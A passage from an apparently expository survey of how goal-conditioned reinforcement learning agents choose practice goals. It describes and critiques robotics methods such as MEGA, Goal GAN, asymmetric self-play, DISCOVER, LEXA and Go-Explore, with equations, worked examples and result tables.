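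If the arm achieves half of its goals in the middle region and a tenth of those in the far region, the middle is worth about 1.3 and the far region 0.6. An agent that could predict its failures would therefore practise the middle first.

MEGA assumes that the agent will succeed instead of making that prediction. It picks the least visited goal among 100 candidates, which in the example is usually a far one. Because the assumption can be wrong, MEGA chooses only from goals that the agent has achieved before and discards those with a low estimated value. Once the agent reaches its goal, it acts more randomly, which can carry it into new territory.

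Pitis and colleagues compared this rule with "diverse" sampling, which draws goals almost uniformly from past achievements. They classed Skew-Fit as diverse sampling, along with DISCERN, a 2019 system by Warde-Farley and colleagues that samples goals evenly from a deliberately varied buffer of past states. Warde-Farley and colleagues mainly wanted to learn a reward function and left better goal selection to later work. The comparison used the same underlying agent throughout and changed only the selection rule, so it tests even sampling, not the complete Skew-Fit or DISCERN systems.

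MEGA learned to move a point from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner in about 100,000 steps (2,000 episodes of 50 steps each). Diverse sampling had not solved the maze after a million steps. It spread its goals evenly over the explored area, most of which was interior with nothing left to find. MEGA also solved a maze with a simulated four-legged walker, lifted a box at least 20 centimetres, and stacked two blocks. Diverse sampling fell behind on these tasks too. Each result comes from three runs, but the differences in the mazes are large.

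Another of their experiments separates the use of a goal as a command from its use as a label. Maximum entropy-based prioritisation, an existing method, does not change the commands but trains more often on experience with rare achievements. Adding it to hindsight experience replay led to some success at lifting the box but none in the point maze. Like relabelling, prioritisation cannot add states that the buffer lacks.

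Pursuing rarely visited states can harm performance. In the stacking task, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate after about five million steps, because there were no walls and the agent started pursuing goals off the table's edge. A variant that gradually switches to the test goals stayed stable, but it requires knowing those goals. Pitis and colleagues add that an unconstrained agent of this kind may set itself unsafe goals. They also suggest that MEGA's more varied experience should make it more robust if the test goals change, but they did not test this.

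### What counts as rare

MEGA's goals had at most six coordinates, chosen by people who knew what the tasks required. Pitis and colleagues suspect that this choice of coordinates is a major reason for MEGA's success. Whether goals are evenly spread depends on the scale used to measure them. If a puck can be anywhere from 1 to 100 centimetres from the arm, spreading goals evenly in centimetres puts 9% of the practice within the first 10 centimetres, while spreading them evenly in the logarithm of the distance puts half of it there.

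The problem is worse with images, because a change to anything in view produces a different image. Suppose a gripper has 100 distinguishable positions and an object has ten resting places on the table. When the object is on the table, the gripper can be anywhere, so there are 1,000 possible images. When the object is in the air, the gripper must be holding it, so there are only 100. An agent that samples all valid images evenly would lift the object in about 9% of its goals. In Skew-Fit's pickup task, 75% of the test goals had the object in the air, but the goals the agent generated showed it there only occasionally. A sampler could satisfy the convergence theorem perfectly and still rarely choose the kind of goal that makes up most of the test.

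One remedy is to remove irrelevant parts of the image. In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) cut out the robot and the static background and train a separate VAE on what remains, so that goals and rewards depend only on the objects. The policy's input still covers the whole scene. They report much faster learning than earlier methods on simulated tasks, including the three used for Skew-Fit. However, they train the object VAE beforehand on images with the object placed at random around the scene, and then keep it fixed, so ROLL starts with coverage that Skew-Fit has to discover.

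Some variation is beyond the agent's control. If a passing shadow falls across the table in 1% of the images, full weighting will put it in half of the goals, though the arm cannot produce one. Researchers call an extreme version of this the noisy-TV problem, in which a screen showing random static supplies endless new images. Such variation does not raise the mutual information objective. A random shadow adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to both $H(G)$ and $H(G \mid S)$, because the state reached does not reveal whether the goal had a shadow in it. But Skew-Fit sets its weights by density alone and leaves $H(G \mid S)$ to the policy, so it keeps proposing goals with shadows.

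Small errors in the density estimates can change the weights a lot. On the door images, a VAE's log-density is around −20,000, and the weight depends on its exponential. If the estimates for two equally common images differ by 10, or 0.05%, then $\alpha = -1$ gives one image about 22,000 times the weight of the other. With $\alpha = -0.5$ the ratio is still about 150. An image can also get a low density just because the VAE reconstructs it badly, in which case the agent will treat glare or a blurred gripper as novel. The choice of estimator matters even for simple coordinates. When Pitis and colleagues replaced their density model in the point maze with a network's prediction error, a common proxy for novelty, the agent made very slow progress.

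A different way to decide what counts is to let the task say so. In *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025) assume that the environment gives a reward of 1 in certain states and 0 elsewhere, and that the agent recognises a rewarding state only on arrival. They want it to visit these states often and evenly. If $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, with earlier moments counting for more, and $S^+$ is the set of rewarding states, the objective is

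$$\mathcal{Z} = \sum_{s \in S^+} \left( d(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(s)^2 \right)$$

The first term counts visits to rewarding states, and the second penalises concentrating those visits in a few states. With three rewarding states, an agent that spends all its time in one scores 0.5, and an agent that divides its time evenly among them scores 0.83. An agent that spends half its time in unrewarding states and divides the rest evenly among the three scores only 0.46, because visits to unrewarding states add nothing.

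The algorithm builds up a collection of policies and picks one at random for each episode. In every round it estimates how often the collection visits each rewarding state, sets the reward there to $1 - d(s)$, trains a new policy on all the recorded data, and adds it to the collection. Singh and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds the shortfall from the best possible collection is at most a term proportional to $1/K$ plus errors from limited data and imperfect value estimates. The proof covers finite state spaces and requires that, for some fixed $C$, no policy visit any state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the current collection does. This is a stricter version of Skew-Fit's full-support condition. The bound multiplies some of the errors by $\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is at least 10,000 when the discount factor is 0.99, so it is more useful for judging the direction of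 progress than for predicting performance.

The method was tested on four simulated control tasks, each with several rewarding regions. Averaged over seven runs, it matched the best of four alternatives on reward and covered the regions with high diversity. One alternative rewarded rarely visited states of every kind. A person can rely on the method's policies to visit all the rewarding regions over many episodes, but cannot ask for a particular one because the policies never receive a goal.

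## Keeping only goals that are possible and worth practising

Skew-Fit wastes episodes on rare images that the arm cannot produce. An agent can also waste them on goals it has already mastered or goals so hard that every attempt fails. Researchers have built feasibility filters, which remove goals the agent cannot reach from its current state, and difficulty filters, which remove goals that would teach it little.

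### Goals that match the scene

RIG's assumption that every imagined goal is reachable fails when the scene varies between episodes. If the puck is red in some episodes and blue in others, the VAE may generate a goal with a red puck in the left corner while the blue puck is on the table, and the arm cannot change the puck's colour. If the latent space represented colour and position separately, the arm could still practise reaching the goal position, because the wrong colour would lower the reward equally at every position. But VAE training doesn't guarantee this separation, and when colour and position are mixed, the position with the highest reward may not be the one in the goal.

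Nair and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with context-conditioned RIG (CC-RIG), whose VAE produces two codes. The scene code $z_c$ comes from the first image of the episode, $s_0$, and the changing code $z_t$ comes mainly from the current image, $s_t$. Training minimises

$$-\log p(s_t \mid z_t, z_c) \;-\; \log p(s_0 \mid z_c) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid s_t, s_0)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

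The first two terms penalise errors in rebuilding the two images. The last is the ordinary VAE term that pulls a code towards a bell curve. Here it applies only to the changing code, so it penalises information in $z_t$ but not in $z_c$. The loss is therefore lowest when the scene code stores the puck's colour and shape, the background and the lighting, and the changing code stores only what moves during the episode.

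To set a goal, the agent samples a code for what can change and attaches the scene code of the current episode. If the puck on the table is blue, the goal shows a blue puck somewhere else. Relabelling also keeps the scene code, so a recorded push of the blue puck is never paired with a goal that shows a red puck.

In a simulated pushing task with a random puck colour in every episode, RIG did not improve on its initial random policy, while CC-RIG came close to an oracle given the true positions. CC-RIG also came close to the oracle in a navigation task with 15 possible wall layouts, where RIG levelled off at a poor result. Better goals are probably only part of the reason, because the new VAE also changes the policy's inputs and the reward. Nair and colleagues list a more informative reward among the VAE's benefits.

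The next test used a real arm that pushed 20 different objects, one at a time, after about three hours of random interaction and a little further practice. Over ten trajectories each, the median final distance from the target was 17.1 centimetres for RIG, 14.0 for CC-RIG, and 11.5 for CC-RIG with objects it had never trained on. The standard deviations were 8.2, 6.9 and 2.9 centimetres, and ten trajectories are too few to establish either difference. If the medians are treated as means, the 3.1-centimetre gap between RIG and CC-RIG is smaller than its standard error of about 3.4 centimetres, and CC-RIG's apparent advantage on new objects is about one standard error.

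The distances that the researchers measured in the camera image are better evidence. Over 40 trajectories per method, they averaged 93.9 pixels for RIG and 56.8 for CC-RIG, a gap of more than four standard errors. With new objects, the average for CC-RIG was 53.1 pixels. CC-RIG therefore pushes better than RIG, and about as well with new objects as with familiar ones, but an error of 11 to 14 centimetres is large in either case.

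In *What Can I Do Here?*, Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021) wanted a robot to imagine suitable goals for objects it had never handled. They called their method visuomotor affordance learning (VAL), after the psychologist's term for what an object allows someone to do with it. One network, a more expressive variant of the VAE, encodes images, and a second generates a plausible outcome from the first image of a scene. Both learn from about 1,000 recorded trajectories with other drawers, pots and toys. A policy trained on the same recordings then practises the imagined goals on the new object for ten attempts, which take less than five minutes.

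| Real-robot task with a new object | VAL before practice | VAL after practice | CC-RIG before practice | CC-RIG after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a shoe | 12.5% | 50% | 0% | 16.6% |
| Close a drawer | 25% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Open a drawer | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Place an object in a tray | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Put a lid on a pot | 37.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

The VAL percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests around eight test attempts per task. That is a small sample, but VAL improved by at least 37.5 percentage points on each of the five tasks.

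VAL's goals were not always strictly feasible. When the model was shown an unfamiliar drawer with a different colour and handle, it generated a red drawer from its training data, both open and closed. Khazatsky and colleagues count this as a useful goal, presumably because a robot that tries to match it will still pull the handle. A goal with impossible details can therefore still be worth pursuing, as long as the reward depends on the parts that the robot can change.

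They also varied the amount of prior data for a simulated grasping task. On the first attempts at an unseen object, the success rate averaged about 35%, and more prior data raised it only slightly. After 150,000 steps of practice, it had risen to about 65% with the most prior data and 40% with the least. In this experiment, more prior data helped mainly by making later practice much more productive.

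### How impossible goals mislead planning and value estimates

Impossible goals do more damage when an agent uses them as steps in a plan or as training data for its value function. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues studied this in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), using a small game where the right answers can be computed exactly. The agent moves around a 12-by-12 board with lava on some squares, collects a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. It cannot drop an item after picking it up.

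A generative model proposed subgoals for an agent playing a game. About 3% of its proposals were not states of the game, such as a board with no agent on it. Another 5% or so were real states that the agent could no longer reach, such as not having the sword after it had picked it up.

A planner that looks for the shortest route will choose an impossible subgoal if it underestimates the distance to that subgoal. The risk grows with the number of subgoals in the plan. If 8% of the proposals are impossible, a random route through five of them contains at least one impossible subgoal about a third of the time, and a planner that searches for unusually short routes may pick such routes more often than that.

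Impossible imagined states cause a different problem in value learning. In a method called Dyna, the agent updates its value estimates from imagined steps in the same way as from real ones. If an imagined next state is impossible, the agent never visits it, so no real reward corrects its estimated value. The update passes any error in that estimate to the state before it, and later updates pass it to earlier states.

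Hindsight relabelling does not prevent these errors, because every substitute goal is a state the agent has reached. An estimator trained only on such goals has no examples of impossible ones and may give them any value. If the substitutes always come from later in the same episode, the estimator also never learns that a state without the sword is unreachable once the agent has the sword.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train a separate network to estimate $D(s,g)$, the number of steps the current policy needs to get from $s$ to $g$:

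$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

with $D(s',g) = 0$ if the next state $s'$ satisfies the goal and infinity if the episode ends there without satisfying it. For an impossible goal, the zero never occurs, so the estimate keeps rising. The network outputs a histogram over step counts up to 16, with the last bar standing for anything longer, so it also gives the probability of arriving within any shorter limit. Half of its training goals come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generative model, which supplies the impossible ones.

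The researchers added this network to two planning agents and to a Dyna agent. After training on only 50 boards, the planners chose far fewer impossible subgoals and did better on newly generated boards. The Dyna agent, which skipped any update whose imagined next state seemed unreachable in one step, also performed much better. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

Using the same network to filter practice goals would be riskier. It estimates what the current policy can do, which suits a planner because a subgoal the policy cannot yet reach is no use in a plan. But if the arm has not yet learned to push the puck into the far corner, that goal may get the same estimate as an impossible one, such as a puck hovering in the air. An agent that rejected both goals would never practise pushing the puck into the far corner.

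### Goals of intermediate difficulty

A filter based on success rates has the same difficulty telling the impossible from the not yet learned, but it can admit harder goals as the agent improves. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train on goals that the agent achieves sometimes but not always. If $R^g(\pi_i)$ is the probability that the policy in round $i$ achieves goal $g$ within the time limit, the useful goals are

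$$\{\, g : 0.1 \le R^g(\pi_i) \le 0.9 \,\}$$

When the reward is sparse, an agent learns almost nothing from goals it rarely reaches and has little left to improve on goals it reaches nearly every time.

Florensa and colleagues' method, Goal GAN, produces such goals with a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to make samples that another, the discriminator, cannot tell from real examples. The real examples are goals from the previous round that fell inside the band. The discriminator also trains on the goals that fell outside it, as examples of what the generator should not produce. A third of the practice goals come from a list of earlier ones, so that the agent does not forget them.

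In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, only about 20% of Goal GAN's practice goals fell inside the target difficulty band, but sampling uniformly from the whole space can be far worse. In another test, a point moved inside a box of up to six dimensions but could reach only a thin slice of it, about 0.02% in six dimensions. Uniform sampling performed badly as the number of dimensions grew, while Goal GAN's performance fell much less. In a two-dimensional maze with several routes, Goal GAN raised the average success rate over all feasible goals from 1.4% to 98% in 100 rounds. With the four-legged robot, a version that trained the generator on every attempted goal, regardless of success rate, learned more slowly, so at least part of the improvement came from choosing goals by difficulty.

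An agent may succeed at a goal only 50% of the time and have nothing left to learn. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that measures of intermediate difficulty are sensitive to randomness in the environment. If a goal depends on a lucky bounce off the edge of the table, a robot arm might achieve it half the time however long it practises, and the goal would always count as intermediate in difficulty. Florensa and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent can learn to achieve any reachable goal reliably.

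### A second policy that sets the goals

Goal GAN has to learn which goals are possible, whereas asymmetric self-play generates only possible goals. One policy, Alice, moves objects around for a fixed number of steps, and the resulting arrangement becomes the goal. Another policy, Bob, must then recreate it from the same starting arrangement. Because both policies control identical arms, Bob could reach the goal by repeating Alice's movements.

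In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained such a pair in simulation at OpenAI. Alice earns 5 points when Bob fails and none when Bob succeeds, plus a point for any valid goal, so training pushes Alice towards goals that are still too hard for Bob. Bob also trains by imitating Alice's recorded movements, but only for goals he failed to reach, because Alice's route is often clumsy and copying it would hinder Bob when he already has a way to reach the goal.

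They tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks, tasks they had designed by hand and left out of training. Bob learned all four. For comparison, they trained other policies directly on the test tasks. Without a curriculum, these policies learned nothing. With a curriculum that gradually moved the goals further from the starting positions, a policy learned only to push and flip a single block. Even with all the hand-designed curricula combined, the policy could not lift or stack.

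In a larger experiment, Bob trained with up to ten objects of random shapes. It then attempted tasks such as setting a table, arranging chess pieces and solving a tangram puzzle, with 100 trials of each. It did reasonably well on many of them but had trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces that fit inside one another, and towers of more than three blocks.

The test tasks are "held-out" in the sense that nobody put them into the training distribution, but Alice may still have set very similar goals. Alice learned to build towers and to lift several blocks at once, so a two-block stack was probably within the range of goals that Bob had practised. A taller tower is more clearly a new combination, and Bob's ability to order the steps generalised only partly to it.

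The result also depends on imitation, since Bob failed every block task without it. The policies trained directly on the test tasks had no solutions to imitate, so the comparison does not show how much of Bob's advantage came from better goals and how much from imitation.

Asymmetric self-play needs a second policy and a simulator that can return the objects to exactly where they were before Alice's turn. When Florensa and colleagues adapted an earlier version of self-play to their four-legged robot, the robot learned more slowly than it did with Goal GAN, even though their graphs didn't count Alice's practice, which took as many episodes as Bob's.

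### Goals on the way to a target

Goal GAN and self-play spread practice across goals near the limit of the agent's ability. If a person has one difficult goal in mind for the agent, much of that practice doesn't bring the agent closer to it. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that knows its target goal $g^\star$ from the start but is far from able to reach it. Before each episode, the agent chooses an easier goal from among the states it has already reached.

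The agent trains several value networks on the same task and favours goals on which their estimates disagree. The estimates should all be high for a goal the agent has mastered and all be low for one it has often tried and failed to reach. They disagree most where the agent's experience is limited or inconsistent. Disagreement has an advantage over success rates because a goal can stop looking informative even if the agent reaches it only some of the time. In the lucky-bounce example, this should happen once the estimates all settle at a success rate of about half. But the estimates can also agree and be wrong, especially for goals unlike any in the training data.

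In DISCOVER, $V(s,g)$ is the networks' average estimate of the negative number of steps from $s$ to $g$, and $\sigma(s,g)$ is the standard deviation of their estimates. From the starting state $s_0$, the agent picks the goal with the highest score:

$$\alpha\,\big[V(s_0,g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\big[V(g,g^\star) + \beta\,\sigma(g,g^\star)\big]$$

The first bracket is high when the goal is easy to reach (achievability) or when the agent is unsure how to reach it (novelty). The second is high when the goal seems close to the target, or might be (relevance). Suppose the target is at the right edge of the table and the agent has four candidates. With invented estimates and $\beta = 1$, the scores are:

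| Candidate goal | First bracket | Second bracket | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just right of the start | −4 | −50 | **−8.6** | −27.0 | −45.4 |
| Halfway to the target | −22 | −25 | −22.3 | **−23.5** | −24.7 |
| Beside the target, reached once by luck | −55 | −5 | −50.0 | −30.0 | **−10.0** |
| As far as halfway, but to the left | −22 | −80 | −27.8 | −51.0 | −74.2 |

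The halfway goal and the goal on the left have the same first bracket, so a rule without a relevance term scores them equally. The weight $\alpha$ controls how ambitious the agent's goals are. To keep the success rate on recent goals near 50%, DISCOVER raises $\alpha$ when the agent fails too often and lowers it when the agent succeeds too often.

The agent has to be told the target, but not how to reach it. It learns $V(g,g^\star)$ from its own experience, so the estimate is little better than a guess early on, when the agent has never been near the target. The uncertainty bonus in the second bracket keeps the agent from committing too soon to a direction that only looks good under that early estimate.

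Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes $N$ before the target becomes achievable. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and for a fixed $\alpha$ below one half, $N$ is at most proportional to

$$\frac{D\,d^2}{\kappa^3}$$

where $D$ is the shortest distance from the start to the target, $d$ is the number of features that describe the value function, and $\kappa$ is how far the agent's range expands when it masters a goal. Doubling the distance doubles the bound, and halving the rate of expansion multiplies it by eight. The size of the goal space does not appear. That matters because exhaustive exploration gets more expensive with every dimension. If a space is ten cells wide in each direction, it has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six.

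The bound assumes that the value function is linear in features the agent already knows, and that each episode gives noisy but unbiased information about the distance from the chosen goal to the target, even though the agent has never made that journey. These are strong assumptions, and value networks that learn from their own estimates guarantee neither. The number of features, $d$, may also grow with the complexity of the environment, in which case a larger space would still raise the bound somewhat through $d^2$. The bound explains why direction should help but does not predict training times.

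The experiments support that explanation. In random mazes of two to six dimensions, MEGA and two other undirected rules eventually succeeded in two dimensions but failed within 50 million steps in every maze with more than three. DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six dimensions. It also learned faster than the alternatives when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze and when an arm had to move a cube past obstacles. On the arm tasks, an agent that always aimed straight for the target did better than some of the undirected agents, which practised in irrelevant parts of an open workspace. Each result is an average of ten runs.

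A person's demonstration of a task gives the agent a route to follow as well as a target. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Cago, a method that picks practice goals along this route. For every state in a demonstration, the agent counts how often it has come close to that state. It finds the furthest state with at least a set number of visits, such as 100, and picks its next goal from a window around that point. If that state is step 80 of a 200-step demonstration, a window of 10% of the demonstration's length on either side gives goals between steps 60 and 100. Once the agent reaches the goal, another policy, trained to imitate the demonstrations, takes over and explores further along the route.

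With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, Cago learned 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards. The researchers tested it on 100 new starting arrangements of each task, using a network that predicts the final goal from the current view. It was the only method to reach high success rates on the three hardest tasks. Performance fell significantly when they replaced the visit counts, which track progress along the demonstration, with a schedule based on training time, or when they always used the end of the demonstration as the goal. The test arrangements were new, but the agent had seen demonstrations of every task, and training required resetting the scene to the start of each demonstration.

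### What a filter can lose

Even an imperfect filter can prevent a lot of wasted practice. Suppose 80% of proposed goals are impossible, as in MAGELLAN, and a filter removes 95% of those but also wrongly removes 10% of the possible ones. The share of practice spent on possible goals rises from 20% to about 82%. However, the agent never attempts the possible goals that were removed, so it gathers little evidence that the filter was wrong.

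Difficulty filters can correct some of these mistakes, because practice on one goal often brings its neighbours within reach. Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy trained on some goals will occasionally achieve nearby ones. The filters work less well when the next goal needs a different skill. An arm that only pushes may never lift the puck by accident, in which case goals with the puck in the air stay at a success rate of zero and never enter the band. Difficulty-based rules had a similar weakness in Castanet and colleagues' mazes.

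DISCOVER and Cago narrow practice on purpose, which is efficient if the person's request is known in advance. But an arm that has practised the route to the right edge of the table may do badly when someone asks for the left edge. Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured success only on the target. They note that the score can be averaged over several targets, which would widen the practice again, but someone would still have to choose the targets.

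## Exploring with a world model, then practising what was found

Most of the methods described so far take their practice goals from states the agent has already reached or, like RIG, from a model trained on images of those states. Such goals take the agent no further than the edge of its experience. It gets beyond that only through random movements, which seldom produce behaviour that requires several coordinated steps.

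Suppose the table has a drawer. Opening it takes ten correct movements in a row, and the arm has four movements to choose from at each step. An arm moving at random in front of the drawer would open it about once in a million attempts. Until it first does, the replay buffer contains no picture of the open drawer, so no weighting rule can pick one as a goal.

Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues addressed this problem in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* by giving the agent two policies: an explorer, which receives no goals and looks for unfamiliar states, and an achiever, which learns to reach the states the agent has found. Their system, Latent Explorer Achiever (LEXA), trains both policies inside a world model and learns from camera images alone.

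### Imagined search, real goals

In each round of training, the world model first learns from all the recorded episodes. Predicting latent states takes less computation than predicting images, so the agent can run many imagined episodes in parallel.

The explorer trains in these imagined episodes. Its reward comes from an ensemble, a group of networks that all learn to predict the next latent state but start from different random weights. If $f_k(s)$ is the prediction of network $k$ and the latent state has $N$ dimensions, the reward is the variance of the predictions, averaged over those dimensions:

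$$r^{e}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \operatorname{Var}_k\big[f_k(s)\big]_n$$

These predictions differ most where the agent has little data, as do the estimates of DISCOVER's value networks. For example, the predictions might be similar when the arm pushes the puck across the middle of the table but differ when it pulls the drawer handle.

Disagreement also handles the noisy-TV problem better than prediction error does. If shadows fall across the table at random, every network will keep mispredicting them. But with enough data, the networks should all settle on the same average prediction, and the reward for watching shadows will fade.

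The explorer maximises the sum of future disagreement, so it can learn to make several familiar movements to reach something unfamiliar. The world model only has to predict well enough to get the gripper to a drawer's handle, where the ensemble's disagreement gives the explorer a reason to pull. It doesn't have to predict correctly what the open drawer looks like. The explorer then acts in the real environment, and if the drawer opens, the camera images of it go into the replay buffer.

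Those images become practice goals for the achiever. RIG generates imagined goals and practises them with the real arm, whereas LEXA takes all its goals from images the agent has seen and does its search for new states and most of its practice in imagination.

To train the achiever, the agent draws a batch of recorded episodes and picks both starting states and goal images from it. A start and its goal can come from different episodes, so the achiever practises some pairs that never occurred in the same episode. The agent imagines a new episode for each goal, so it doesn't need relabelling.

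The achiever also practises in the real environment, where it runs half of the episodes and the explorer runs the other half. In each of its episodes, the achiever tries to reach an image drawn uniformly from the buffer. These trials can correct the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that the puck moves when the gripper passes close by, the achiever may learn to pass the puck without touching it. When it tries this in the real environment, the puck stays where it was, and the model trains on the recording in the next round.

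### Cosine and temporal distance

Mendonca and colleagues tried two rewards for the achiever. Cosine distance compares the directions of the current latent state $s$ and the latent state $s_g$ inferred from the goal image:

$$r^{g}(s, s_g) = \frac{s \cdot s_g}{\lVert s \rVert\, \lVert s_g \rVert}$$

This reward produced policies that matched the robot's position and ignored the objects. Suppose that the arm accounts for 90% of the squared length of each latent vector and the puck for 10%, and that a part in the wrong position contributes nothing to the similarity. The reward is then 0.9 when only the arm is in the right position and 0.1 when only the puck is. The achiever can earn most of the reward in a few steps by matching the arm's posture in the goal. To move the puck, it would then have to leave that posture and lose reward until the arm returned to it.

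Temporal distance is the number of steps the achiever needs to get from one image to the other. A network $d$ learns to estimate it from pairs of images $k$ steps apart in the achiever's imagined episodes:

$$d(e_t, e_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H}, \qquad r^{g} = -d(e_t, e_g)$$

Here $e$ is the encoding of an image and $H$ is the length of an imagined episode. If the arm can reach any posture in four steps but needs twelve to push the puck back into place, a misplaced puck carries about three times the penalty of a misplaced arm, no matter how few pixels the puck covers.

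Two images from one imagined episode are never more than $H$ steps apart, so the network would have no examples of distant goals. Mendonca and colleagues therefore take a tenth of the training pairs from different episodes and assign them the maximum distance. Some of these labels must be wrong, because two episodes can pass through nearly the same scene, but the agent learned more slowly without these pairs.

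The estimate also depends on the achiever's current ability. If the achiever takes an indirect route to move the puck, the network learns the length of that route, and the estimate improves only as the achiever improves.

### What LEXA could reach

Earlier benchmarks had become too easy, so Mendonca and colleagues built a new one. They say it has 40 test goals, although the counts for its four environments add up to 44. A two-legged walker and a four-legged robot each have 12 body poses to copy. An arm with two blocks and two bins has eight goals. A robot in a simulated kitchen has 12 goals, such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet, and some goals combine two tasks. An attempt succeeds only if the goal is met at the final step, and in the kitchen the robot must also leave every other object undisturbed.

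Mendonca and colleagues compared LEXA with four earlier methods. Skew-Fit kept its original form, without a world model. Dynamical distance learning (DDL) learns a temporal distance but has no separate explorer. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) imitates the recorded actions that led to each goal. Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) learns a range of behaviours that a second network can tell apart by the states they lead to. They gave GCSL and DIAYN LEXA's explorer. The table shows the average success rate over the test goals in each environment, from three training runs.

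| Method | Kitchen | Bins | Four-legged robot | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, temporal distance | 37.5% | 69.4% | 31.4% | 36.7% |
| LEXA, cosine distance | 6.0% | 45.8% | 56.1% | 73.1% |
| DDL | 0% | 35.4% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| DIAYN with LEXA's explorer | 0% | 13.7% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GCSL with LEXA's explorer | 0% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 1.1% |
| Skew-Fit | 0.2% | 15.8% | 5.5% | 0.0% |

Temporal distance did better in the two environments with objects, and cosine distance did better when the goal was a pose. A robot can control nearly everything in a picture of its own body, so it makes sense to match the whole picture for pose goals, and the agent doesn't have to learn cosine distance first.

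On Skew-Fit's own simulated pushing task, LEXA left the puck an average of 2.3 centimetres from its target, compared with 4.9 for Skew-Fit and 7.7 for RIG. On the pickup task the errors were 1.4, 1.8 and 3.7 centimetres.

LEXA and Skew-Fit differ in world model, reward and exploration method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of exploration. A cleaner test removed only LEXA's separate explorer. In the bins environment, the resulting agent did not discover the more interesting tasks. Mendonca and colleagues also recorded when an agent happened to solve a test task during training. LEXA did this much more often than Skew-Fit on tasks with several objects.

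By this record, some of the test goals were not entirely new to the agent. Nobody gave it the test images during training, but the explorer had already produced some of the same arrangements. As with Skew-Fit, many of the successes were therefore probably on goals within the range the agent had covered by the end of training.

An agent may also find a state without learning to return to it. GCSL and DIAYN had the same explorer as LEXA, yet neither solved any kitchen task or got above 2% on the walker. DIAYN could move an arm to a given position, but when the goal involved an object, it did little more than match the arm's position. Mendonca and colleagues suspect that the exploration data was too varied for GCSL to fit. Zhou, Dong and Kao's results suggest that distant goals are another reason. Imitation was the kind of training that suffered most from such goals, and GCSL learns by imitation,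 using goals from anywhere later in an episode, up to 150 steps away with the bins and 1,000 with the walker.

DDL had no separate explorer. It failed in the kitchen, but on the walker it did slightly better than LEXA with temporal distance, probably because a robot can get into many different poses without deliberately searching for them.

### Returning before exploring

LEXA's exploration episodes begin at the usual starting position. If getting to the drawer takes most of an episode, the explorer has little time left to try the handle. To address this, *Go-Explore* (2019) had already proposed returning to a promising state before exploring further.

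In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the agent keeps an archive of the states it has visited and groups similar ones into cells. It picks a cell, returns to it without exploring randomly on the way, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. The paper argues that this prevents two common failures. In "detachment", the agent loses track of a promising area and stops going there. In "derailment", random exploratory actions knock the agent off course before it gets back to the area.

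In a simulator, the agent can return instantly by restoring a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm was rewarded only for placing the object on the right shelf. Neither a standard algorithm nor an agent with a bonus for visiting rare cells earned that reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to fill all four shelves in about a fiftieth as many frames. A policy trained on its recordings then succeeded in 99% of trials.

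However, the designers supplied the cells. A cell recorded the gripper's rough position, whether it was touching or holding the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, the positions of the door and latch. Supplying the cells removes Skew-Fit's problem of determining which differences between images matter.

Real robots cannot restore a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version in which a goal-conditioned policy returns to the chosen cell by following the best recorded route. On two hard Atari games, the agent explored either by taking random actions or by using this policy to pursue further goals. The policy eventually discovered more than four times as many new cells as random actions did.

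### Choosing a goal by what it makes the agent do

Going back to the rarest known state can still waste time, because the policy may fail to get there or the state may be a dead end. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEG, a method that uses the world model to predict what each goal would lead to. PEG combines LEXA's two policies in one episode, with the achiever pursuing a goal for the first half and the explorer taking over for the second.

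Before the episode, the agent runs the achiever on many candidate goals inside the world model. It then scores each goal $g$ by how much the explorer could expect to discover from the state $s_T$ where the achiever ends up:

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_T \sim p(\cdot \mid g)}\left[V^{E}(s_T)\right]$$

$V^E$ is the explorer's value function, which estimates the sum of its future disagreement rewards. The formula scores the state the achiever ends up in, which may not resemble the goal. Suppose aiming for the far corner makes an unskilled arm miss the puck, while aiming for a point just off the table makes it push the puck up to the drawer. PEG would choose the point off the table, even though the arm cannot leave the puck there.

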